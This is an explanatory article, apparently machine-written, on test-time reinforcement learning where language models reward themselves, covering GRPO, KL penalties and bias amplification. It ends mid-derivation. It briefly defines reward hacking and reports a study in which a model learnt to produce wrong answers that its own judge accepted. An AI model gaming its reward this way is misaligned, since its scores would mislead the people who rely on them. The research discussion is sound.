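# Test-time reinforcement learning from a model's own self-evaluation, and whether self-reward amplifies existing biases

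## What is test-time reinforcement learning from self-evaluation?

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a language model, while it is in use, on the questions it has to answer. The model writes several responses to each question and scores them itself, without an answer key. These scores are called self-rewards. A training algorithm then changes the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

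He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, ran the procedure on a small scale. They gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open Alibaba model with 1.7 billion parameters, 40 competition maths problems from AMC23 without the answers. The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and a program found the most common final answer. Responses that ended in that answer received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0. An update then shifted the model towards the rewarded responses. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress. Accuracy on the 40 problems rose and then held steady. It also rose on AIME24, a separate competition set not used in training.

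### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which is called a policy and usually written π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the response. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy. Because sampling is random, rollouts on the same problem can follow different lines of reasoning and reach different answers.

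A reward is a number attached to a rollout. In classical reinforcement learning, each action changes the situation for the next one, as when a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that language models are usually trained in a simpler set-up, where an episode is one prompt and one response, and the reward applies to the whole response. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, a solution that goes wrong only in its last line gets the same reward as gibberish, and a lucky guess receives as much as a proof.

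A model can score its own rollouts by how much they agree with one another, as in the 40-problem run. It can instead use its confidence, meaning how high a probability it assigned to the tokens it wrote. Or it can reread a response and judge it against a stated criterion, which may be a single question ("is this answer correct?") or a detailed marking scheme.

### The policy-gradient step

The reward has to reach the parameters, the numbers inside the network that fix all its probabilities. Lambert boils the usual method down to one line:

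Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log π(y | x)

θ stands for the parameters and Δθ for the change to them. The term ∇θ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make response y more likely, and Ψ measures how good the response was. A positive Ψ makes the response more likely, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely. The algorithm computes this change for each rollout and adds up the changes.

Ψ is usually the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of the rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose five of eight rollouts agree and earn 1, while the other three earn 0. The average is 0.625, so Ψ is +0.375 for each of the five and −0.625 for each of the other three. The update makes the majority answer more likely and the minority answers less likely. If all eight agree, Ψ is zero for every rollout and the problem contributes nothing to the update, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

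At the level of behaviour, the update changes the model's strategy weights, which are the probabilities that it uses each approach to a certain kind of problem. For example, a model might set up an equation 60% of the time and try numbers 40% of the time. A toy program could keep these weights in an explicit table, which training would edit. If equations always earned a reward of 1 and trying numbers always earned 0, one policy-gradient step of size 1 on the logarithms of the weights would move them from 0.60 and 0.40 to about 0.71 and 0.29.

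A real model has no such table. The probability of setting up an equation depends on very many of its 1.7 billion parameters together, and researchers usually estimate it by sampling. The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training step that changes the strategy weights on one problem can change them on problems the model has never seen. The gain on AIME24 is an example, but an unwanted habit could spread the same way. The mathematical analysis by He and colleagues tracks the probability of the majority answer directly, so it has to assume that each change to the parameters raises that probability.

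### The penalty for drifting

Nothing in the policy-gradient step stops the model from moving a long way from where it started. Trainers can therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, and maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the model from before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the current policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. In the example of the two strategies, with the starting weights as reference, the weight on equations stops at about 0.80 when β = 1 but rises above 0.999 when β = 0.1, because a weak penalty does little to restrain a reward that always favors the same strategy.

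*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the penalty is meant to keep the model near its initial policy and so prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. It adds that some recent work leaves the penalty out. Lambert likewise finds that many recipes for training reasoning models switch it off, and the default settings behind the 40-problem run don't include it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, propose a variant in which the penalty's reference is the model as it was one step earlier. Because this reference moves with the model, the penalty restrains each step but doesn't limit how far the model can move over many steps.

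### Procedures that look similar

Picking the best of several samples also starts with many rollouts, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. For example, a system can take a vote among eight responses and report the winner, which is often better than a single attempt. Revising an answer in the prompt doesn't change the parameters either. The model writes a draft, then a criticism, then a second draft, and the criticism affects only what follows it in that conversation.

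Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call both of these test-time scaling, which means using more computation on the question at hand, typically with no lasting change. They reserve "test-time learning" for methods in which feedback changes stored state that the deployed system keeps using. They count prompts and external memories as stored state, but test-time reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, also separate updating a model from refining its outputs. Their term "self-improvement" is broader than self-reward because it allows teacher models and outside verifiers, as long as no person has to keep supervising.

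Test-time reinforcement learning from self-evaluation closely resembles reinforcement learning with an answer key. With a key, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the true answer. Without one, the most frequent answer among the rollouts can replace the true answer as a "pseudo-label". The sampling, answer extraction and update rule can all stay the same. But unlike a fixed answer key, the pseudo-label is recomputed from the updated model every round, so the model can end up training towards its own mistakes.

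Some rewards need no human-written answer key but are still not self-rewards. For example, a program can run code against tests, and a proof checker can verify a proof. He et al. class such rewards as external because the result of the check does not depend on the model's internal probabilities.

### A short history

The idea of learning from one's own confident guesses is older than language models, and He and colleagues trace it to work on classifiers, citing entropy minimisation (training a classifier to be less uncertain) from 2004 and pseudo-labelling from 2013. In computer vision, *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) moved the learning to the moment of use. Image classifiers do badly on pictures unlike their training data, so the paper proposed updating the classifier on the single unlabelled test picture before it made its prediction.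 The update used an auxiliary task that needs no label, such as working out how far the picture had been rotated.

Tent, a later method, dropped the auxiliary task. It adjusts a small subset of the classifier's parameters to make its predictions on the test data less uncertain. Niu and colleagues point out that this assumes confident predictions are usually correct, and warn that such methods can reinforce confident mistakes. The concern about self-reward therefore predates the method's use in language models.

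In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a model's grades of its own responses to train it. They first trained Meta's open model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt, graded them out of five against a written marking scheme, and was trained to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.94% to 20.44%. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which the researchers took as a sign that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Although this was ordinary training with human seed data rather than learning at test time, it showed that a model could supply its own training signal for open-ended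 writing, where a vote over final answers doesn't work.

In April 2025, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined the two lines of research by applying reinforcement learning to unlabelled test questions, with a majority vote as the reward. It reported large gains on maths benchmarks, and "TTRL" has since become the common abbreviation for the approach.

Most follow-up work tries to get a better signal from the same rollouts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights the votes by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps. *CoRE* (2026) keeps the sampling and the update rule but replaces the rule that turns a group of rollouts into rewards. Other groups have tried methods that don't rely on the vote alone. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists checking with external tools, curricula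 that account for difficulty, and training a verifier alongside the model that writes the answers.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Whether self-reward amplifies existing biases depends on what counts as a bias, and the word covers at least three different things here.

Wang and colleagues (2026) define the population majority as the answer a model would give most often if sampled without limit. When that answer is wrong, they call the problem population-majority bias, which they distinguish from bad luck in a small sample. If a model answers a two-choice question correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote among nine rollouts picks the wrong answer about 73% of the time, and a vote among 101 rollouts does so about 98% of the time. Extra sampling removes the effect of luck but not the bias, so the vote looks more trustworthy as it becomes more reliably wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that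 such a bias is in general impossible to identify without outside supervision.

A judge may also prefer something unrelated to quality, such as length, a confident tone or a familiar style. Simple scoring formulas can have the same fault. He et al. tested a reward equal to the probability of the whole response. Each additional token multiplies that probability by at most one, so the reward favours short responses regardless of content.

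In the remaining, everyday sense, a bias is a social, political or behavioural leaning, such as a stereotype about who does which job, a tilt towards one party, or a habit of agreeing with the user. Many of the questions that reveal such leanings have no correct answer. Benchmark accuracy can rise while a leaning grows stronger, and nobody will notice the change unless they measure the leaning separately.

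"Confirmation bias", a frequent phrase in this literature, refers to the process in which a model trains on its own error as if it were a correct label and becomes more likely to repeat it. It is not one of the three faults above.

### Can a score that comes from the model correct the model?

A model may be able to improve from its own evaluations because a set of rollouts holds information that a single response does not. Suppose a model solves a problem in three of eight rollouts and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other five. The right answer wins the vote, and the update makes it more likely, even though most of the rollouts were wrong. Having the model judge its answers might help in a similar way, since checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one.

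If the five wrong rollouts instead share the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote under the same arithmetic, and the update makes the correct solutions less likely. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases because, as *CoRE* puts it, the self-generated signal "is the only supervision the model receives". The result therefore depends largely on how often a model's mistakes scatter and how often they agree, which is an empirical question. A judge is also useful only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the model it grades, and here the two are the same model.

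He et al. are mostly sceptical. They argue that self-rewards based on voting or confidence sharpen a policy, concentrating probability on responses it already favoured, and that this helps only where those responses are right. Zuo et al. are more hopeful, since their trained models did better than a majority vote of the original ones. Both groups used open models that are small by current standards, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters in Zuo et al.'s main experiments, and almost all other measurements in this field come from models of similar size. It is unknown how far the findings apply to much larger commercial models.

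## How does a model turn scores of its own answers into new weights?

Most experiments on self-reward use an update rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024. GRPO accepts any number as a score, so it works with every kind of self-reward. *No Free Lunch* (2025) therefore describes self-reward methods as new ways of producing a reward rather than separate reinforcement learning algorithms.

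### One update, step by step

The model samples a group of N responses to one question, and each response i gets a score r_i. GRPO converts the scores into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_N)) / std(r_1, …, r_N)

The advantage replaces Ψ in the policy-gradient formula. It is still the reward minus the group average, but now divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the earlier example, where five of eight rollouts agree, the standard deviation is 0.48. Each of the five gets an advantage of +0.77, and each of the other three gets −1.29. When seven of eight agree, each of the seven gets +0.38 and the other gets −2.65, so the update pushes hardest against rare answers.

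Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. Four responses with confidence scores of 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 receive the same advantages as four with scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Unless all the scores are equal, GRPO raises the probability of the above-average responses, even if the whole group is poor.

Every token in a response shares that response's advantage. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, write out the quantity that GRPO maximises for each token:

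min( c · A, clip(c, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here c is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. It starts at 1 and changes as the algorithm takes gradient steps on the same batch of responses. The clip function limits c to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in a high-scoring response stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a low-scoring response stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. This limits how far one batch of noisy scores can move the model.

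The algorithm averages this quantity over the tokens of each response and then over the group, and subtracts the KL penalty (with β = 0.005 in most of the runs by Zhao and colleagues). Because it averages within each response first, a token in a 1,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token with the same advantage in a 100-token response. Some later versions weight all tokens equally instead. After the update, the model samples a new group and the cycle repeats.

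### The same step on a table of strategies

The effect on behaviour is easier to see with an explicit table of strategy weights. Suppose a program stores a weight w_k for each strategy k, and after each round it knows s_k, the average self-reward of the responses that used that strategy. It can then update the table with

w_k ← w_k · exp(η · s_k) / Z

where η is the step size and Z is the sum of w_j · exp(η · s_j) over all strategies, which makes the new weights add up to 1.

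Suppose a model sets up an equation 50% of the time, tries numbers 30% of the time and guesses 20% of the time, and these strategies score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on average. With η = 1, their weights become 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13. Trying numbers loses weight despite its positive score because a strategy gains weight only if exp(η · s_k) is greater than Z, the weighted average of these exponentials. Z acts as a baseline, like the group average in GRPO. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the new weights.

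For small η, the rule multiplies each weight by roughly 1 + η(s_k − s̄), where s̄ is the average score under the current weights. The policy gradient also pushes in proportion to score minus average, so both forms move probability towards high scorers. The KL penalty gives an exact link between them. He and colleagues start from a standard result: the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

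π_new(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

If the reference is the current policy and η = 1/β, this is the table rule. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one strategy to another brings no gain, so log(w_new / w_old) must equal s_k / β plus a constant shared by all strategies. Taking exponentials gives the rule, and the constant becomes Z.

The table rule therefore reaches the optimum of the penalised objective in one update, while a gradient step moves only part of the way there. In the earlier example, one gradient step raised the weight on equations from 0.60 to 0.71, while the table rule with η = 1 raises it to 0.80, the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1.

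The table has a score for every strategy in every round, but a language model can only score the answers it samples. If it uses a strategy 1% of the time, a batch of 64 rollouts has about a 53% chance of not including that strategy, in which case the batch can't reward it. It is also less clear what counts as a strategy for a language model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that a model's many possible texts for a problem usually fall into a small number of "reasoning modes", such as standard solution templates, and analyses GRPO as if each mode were one row of a table with its own share of the probability.

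The self-scored table is an illustration. The nearest published systems also keep adjustable numbers on top of a frozen language model, but their scores come from outside the model. In *Meta-Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Sequential Decision Making* (2025), a program chooses among alternative prompts for a model using EXP3, an algorithm for repeated gambles, and scores from a task-specific evaluator. EXP3 makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its accumulated score, as the table rule does when applied repeatedly from equal weights.

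A language model picks its next action by multiplying its hidden state (the list of numbers that summarises the text so far) by a fixed set of numbers for each action. *OLIVIA* (2026) replaces those fixed numbers with adjustable ones that start at the model's own values and change with feedback during use. *MemRL* (2026) attaches a learned value to each stored memory and updates it from rewards that the environment returns. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) has a frozen model compare its own rollouts and write the lessons into a library of text that later prompts include, so it produces no numerical weights.

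### Scores from agreement

If a_i is the final answer of rollout i and y* is the pseudo-label, the majority-vote reward is:

y* = argmax_a Σ_i 1[a_i = a]

r_i = 1 if a_i = y*, and 0 otherwise

The notation 1[…] means 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. *TTVS* (2026) uses this rule unchanged, a year after Zuo and colleagues introduced it for test-time training. The answer with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them, though people call the rule a majority vote. When answers tie, *SeRL* (2025) picks the shortest, which builds in a small preference for brevity.

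He et al. list a softer version, EMPO, which groups responses by meaning and rewards each one with the fraction of responses in its cluster, so a response in a cluster of five out of eight gets 0.625. In another, Co-Reward, the model also answers a paraphrase of the question, and a response gets a second point if it matches the winning answer to the paraphrase.

Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question for the vote and used 32 of them for the GRPO update. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark and tested it on the same questions. AIME 2024 and AMC are sets of competition problems, MATH-500 is a broader set of 500 maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They trained for 80 passes ("episodes") on AIME, 30 on AMC and 10 on MATH-500. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training, averaged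 over 16 sampled responses to each question.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
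| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (non-thinking mode) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The best-known result is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rise from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024. Zuo and colleagues' conference slides show a rise from 16.7 to 43.3 for the same model and benchmark. Those scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token and so gives one fixed response per question. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the model went from 5 correct answers to 13 under greedy decoding.

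Gains outside the Qwen family were mostly smaller. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8 to 0 on AIME while gaining about 10 points on MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been heavily trained for reasoning, still rose from 51.7 to 69.2 on AIME. No model gained much on GPQA-Diamond, and one got worse. A likely reason is that wrong answers to a four-option question are split among only three choices, so one of them can win the vote more easily than in a competition problem with an open numerical answer.

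A model trained to agree with its own majority vote can become more accurate than the original model's vote. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, Zuo and colleagues found that the average single response after training was over 20 points more accurate than a 16-way vote of the original model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average response after training beat a 64-way vote of the original on every benchmark they checked. They credit this to training online, where the vote that supplies each round's labels improves as the model does. On MATH-500, the accuracy curve came close to that of a model trained directly on the true answers to the same questions.

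Two other results in the paper suggest that not all of this gain comes from better mathematics. One is a drop in response length. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a cap of 3,072, and accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Before training, the model did worse on these problems than on those of middling difficulty (36.3%), so difficulty can't explain its low score. It was probably failing many easy problems by rambling until it reached the cap, and training on the vote taught it to stop sooner. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose much less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

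The other is the same small model's greedy score on AIME, meaning its accuracy when it always takes the most probable token. That score was 20.0% both before and after training, while the model's average over sampled responses rose from 7.7% to 15.8%. The samples moved closer to the model's existing greedy responses, as sharpening alone would make them do. On AMC, however, the greedy score rose from 32.5% to 53.0%, so training must have changed the greedy response itself on many problems.

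### Scores from confidence

A confidence score needs no comparison between responses. It summarises how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were as it wrote. Zhao and colleagues use self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from the uniform distribution U, in which all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely:

self-certainty(y | x) = (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( U ‖ π(· | x, y_<t) )

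KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ_j log(V · p_j)

|y| is the number of tokens in the response, y_<t is the part written before step t, and p_j is the probability of token j. Negative entropy is a close relative:

r(x, y) = −(1/|y|) Σ_t H( π(· | x, y_<t) ), with H(p) = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

Sequence probability uses only the tokens that the model actually wrote:

r(x, y) = Π_t π(y_t | x, y_<t)

The logarithm of the product of the token probabilities, divided by the response's length, gives the average log-probability per token, which He et al. call trajectory-level entropy. Dividing by length removes the automatic advantage of short responses.

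A made-up vocabulary of four tokens shows how the measures differ. If the probabilities are 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.94 and the self-certainty is 0.43. If they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.17 and the self-certainty rises to 2.08. At 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, the entropy is 0.02, close to its minimum of zero, but the self-certainty is 3.80 and has no upper limit. Self-certainty therefore keeps rewarding the model for making unlikely tokens even less likely, long after one token is almost certain to be chosen. Neither entropy nor self-certainty depends on which token the model draws. If it draws a 0.01 token from the second distribution, the sequence probability drops a hundredfold, but the other two scores for that step stay the same.

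Zhao and colleagues used ordinary training, not test-time training: they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with seven responses to each, then tested it on other problems. They compared three rewards under identical settings. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with self-certainty, and to 63.6% with either the true answers or a vote. On the LiveCodeBench programming test, self-certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the other two rewards left it slightly below where it began. The researchers attribute this to the confidence reward covering the whole response, including the reasoning, which they say teaches habits that carry over to other tasks.

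The result for their smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, calls for more caution. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. It had been producing repetitive gibberish, and a model that gets almost nothing right can gain a lot just by writing readable solutions. Here too, much of the measured improvement probably comes from recovering an ability the model already had.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop that uses the same kind of score, the log-probability of a response, but updates the weights differently. It trains on pairs of responses with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The paper points out that this reward pushes the model towards sequences "it already deems plausible".

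### Scores from a stated criterion

When a model judges a response against a stated criterion, it writes a verdict, which a program converts into a number. In the simplest design, the verdict is yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes such a judge as a baseline. A frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B evaluates each answer, and the reward is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for anything else. The researchers could replace this judge with agreement among rollouts, or with their own method of testing evidence, without changing the rest of the GRPO setup.

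With yes-or-no verdicts, every rollout in a group can get the same label even when the rollouts differ a lot in quality. The model then learns nothing from the group, just as with a unanimous vote. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) addresses this by having a language-model judge compare the rollouts in pairs. Each rollout gets 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie, and its points are added up.

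A rubric (a list of criteria) also gives finer scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form, in which v_j is the weight of criterion c_j and s is the score on that criterion alone:

r(x, y) = Σ_j v_j · s(c_j, x, y)

Yuan and colleagues used an early version of this method in 2024. Their grading prompt awarded up to five points, one each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert quality. The model wrote a short justification before each score. Because its scores varied between attempts, it graded every response three times and the program averaged the results. DPO then trained the model on 3,964 pairs of best and worst responses in the first round and 6,942 in the second. GPT-4 judged the model after one round better than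 its predecessor in 55.5% of comparisons and worse in 11.7%. The updated model graded the next round's responses, so its grading standards could shift along with its answers.

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (also known as "RLSR"), applied the idea to mathematics, using GRPO. Qwen 2.5 7B solved Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, a player can make 19 as 7 × 3 − 2. A frozen copy of the same model received only the puzzle and the final answer, and output "correct" or "incorrect". Under the most explicit of four judging prompts, performance rose by about 20%, roughly as much as when a program checked the arithmetic. Under the other three, the model learnt to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted.

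In a second experiment, Simonds and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B write its own practice integrals, solve them and judge the solutions. The model then scored 43% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, 8% better than the starting model. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point difference is a fifth of a problem and means very little.

A third experiment tested whether a judge has to be better at the task than the model it grades. With GPT-4o as judge, a stronger Qwen model trained on DeepSeek outputs rose from 50% to 67% on the integrals. GPT-4o was worse at the problems than the model it graded, so the result supports the assumption behind self-judging that checking can be easier than solving, although using a separate judge is not self-reward.

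For questions without a single right answer, the fullest example is *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with a separate rubric for each conversation. The model being trained judged whether each of its responses met each criterion. Its reward was the points earned divided by the total of all positive points, limited to the range 0 to 1. Some criteria carry negative points. For example, if a rubric gives +5 and +3 for two good features and −4 for a dangerous one, a response with the first good feature and the dangerous one earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

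On 1,000 harder conversations graded by GPT-4.1, the score rose from 0.147 to 0.500. Training with a frozen copy as judge reached 0.446, so letting the judge change along with the model did no harm here and may have helped. The responses became more complete, but also longer and less clear. Unlike the Countdown self-judge, this judge had outside guidance from rubrics that drew on physicians' expertise and specified what a good answer to each question should contain. The result is good evidence that a 32-billion-parameter model can apply a detailed external standard to its own work, but much weaker evidence that it could have supplied the standard itself.

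### What each score costs, and where it fits

Voting takes a lot of compute because each reward requires many full responses. If each episode is one pass over the questions, Zuo and colleagues generated 5,120 responses per AIME problem, eighty times as many as a single 64-way vote needs. They ran their experiments on eight Nvidia A100 processors. That much compute makes sense for a batch of similar hard questions, where the gains can carry over from one problem to the next, but hardly for a single user's passing question. Voting also depends on a program that can extract the answers and tell whether two of them match. According to He and colleagues, maths meets this condition but many general tasks do not.

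Confidence scores take almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities. GRPO still needs a group of responses for its average, but seven were enough for Zhao and colleagues. The method doesn't need to extract a final answer, so it can handle code, explanations and other text where no two responses match. It suits tasks where a model's more fluent responses also tend to be more accurate.

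Grading against a stated criterion requires a second round of text generation. Yuan and colleagues needed twelve gradings, three for each of four responses, to get one training pair. Ye and colleagues graded four responses per conversation on about eleven criteria each, or about 44 judgements per question. With a separate grading model, scoring took 70–80% of the time of each training step, and having the model grade itself on the same processors cut the step time by up to 30%. Comparing every pair in a group of N responses takes N(N − 1)/2 judgements, or 28 for a group of eight. The Countdown judge needed far less computation because it read one short answer and returned one word. The extra computation is easiest to justify for open-ended writing and advice, where there is no final answer to vote on and a confident tone is weak evidence of quality.

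## Where do the weights go when the update is repeated?

Test-time training repeats its update dozens or hundreds of times, and each round is scored by the policy that the previous round produced, so a small preference can compound. The end point is easier to find if we first assume that every update reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, because that optimum has an exact formula.

### The optimum of one update

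For a single prompt, with the current policy π as the reference, that optimum is the table rule with η = 1/β, applied to responses instead of strategies:

π*(y) = π(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The odds between any two responses a and b don't depend on Z, which only makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π(a) / π(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

One full update therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor that depends only on β and the gap between their scores.

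### A habit and a better alternative

Suppose a model has a habitual strategy A, with weight 0.8 and quality 0.6, and a better strategy B, with weight 0.2 and quality 0.9. Quality is the average score a perfect judge would give. As in the table of strategy weights, each strategy has a single score, and the update only moves weight between strategies.

With accurate scores and β = 0.1, one update raises the odds of B against A from 0.25 to 0.25 · e³, or about 5, so B's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.83.

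If the judge's bias toward A's style adds 0.4 to A's score, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.9, so B's weight falls to 0.08. The average self-reward rises from 0.98 to 0.99 while the average quality falls from 0.66 to 0.63, so anyone who tracked only the self-reward would think the training had worked.

A majority vote can do the same damage without a judge. On a question where A always leads to one answer and B to another, A's answer wins the vote, so A gets a reward of 1 and B gets 0. With β = 1, B's weight again falls to 0.08. The table shows B's weight over three full updates, starting from 0.20.

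| Source of the scores | β | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.9995 |
| Judge that adds 0.2 to A | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Judge that adds 0.4 to A | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The strategy with the higher score eventually gets nearly all the weight, and the starting weights affect only how long this takes. If B has the higher score, it overtakes A after β · ln(w_A/w_B) / (s_B − s_A) updates. With accurate scores, B would need two updates if it started at 1% and five if it started at one in a million. Repeated updates can therefore make even a very rare strategy dominant, provided its score doesn't depend on how often the model uses it. If the judge is biased toward A, B still overtakes A as long as the bias is smaller than 0.3, the real difference in quality, but it needs more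 updates. A bias above 0.3 drives B's weight toward zero.

Under the vote, by contrast, the more common strategy scores higher because it is more common, regardless of its quality, so each update increases its lead. A judge that favours whatever the model usually writes has the same effect once its preference outweighs the difference in quality.

No kind of score helps a strategy that the model never samples. A batch of 64 rollouts has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of containing a one-in-a-million strategy, so in practice the five quick updates would start only after a very long wait.

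However, the vote counts answers, and two strategies can reach the same answer. Suppose A produces 80% of the rollouts on a question and B produces 20%, and that A's rollouts are correct 60% of the time and B's 90%. The correct answer then wins with 66% of the votes. A's rollouts earn 0.6 on average and B's earn 0.9, the same rewards an accurate judge would give. A vote therefore favours the more reliable strategy when the popular answer is right, but suppresses the better strategy when only that strategy reaches the right answer.

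### Small steps instead of full updates

As the updates get smaller, the repeated rule turns into the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how competing types spread through a population:

dw_k/dt = w_k · (s_k − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score under the current weights. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) summarises the equation as "Grow what is above average". *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the same equation but calls it an idealisation, because ordinary policy-gradient steps follow a different path.

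The difference matters for rare strategies. With two strategies, the replicator equation changes the logarithm of the odds at a rate of s_B − s_A, regardless of the weights. Ordinary gradient steps on the logarithms of the weights change it at a rate of 2 · w_A · w_B · (s_B − s_A), which is about a third as fast at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and about a fiftieth as fast at 0.99 and 0.01. Gradient training is therefore slower to replace an established strategy with a better but rare one, even when the scores are accurate, and the rare strategy is also hard to sample in the first place.

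Only above-average strategies gain weight, so being correct doesn't guarantee that a strategy survives. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives replicator-like dynamics for training with verifiable rewards, where the scores come from checked answers, and concludes that correct but less general strategies can lose probability. Some narrowing therefore happens under any reward, but self-reward changes which strategy survives.

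### The convergence theorem

The two-strategy example uses full updates and a fixed winner. He and colleagues prove a more general result for the majority-vote reward. Let p be the probability that a rollout ends in the winning answer. A full update multiplies the weight of every such rollout by e^(1/β) and then rescales, so

p* = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

The theorem makes two assumptions:

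- Majority stability: the same answer wins the vote in every round.
- Effective learning: every update raises the probability of that answer.

Under these assumptions, p converges geometrically to 1. Each round eventually multiplies the shortfall, 1 − p, by a constant factor, which He and colleagues give as e^(−1/β). For β = 1, about 37% of the shortfall remains after each round.

The proof treats a real update as a partial one that covers a fraction η of the distance from p to p*. When p is already close to 1, such an update multiplies the shortfall by about

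1 − η · (1 − e^(−1/β))

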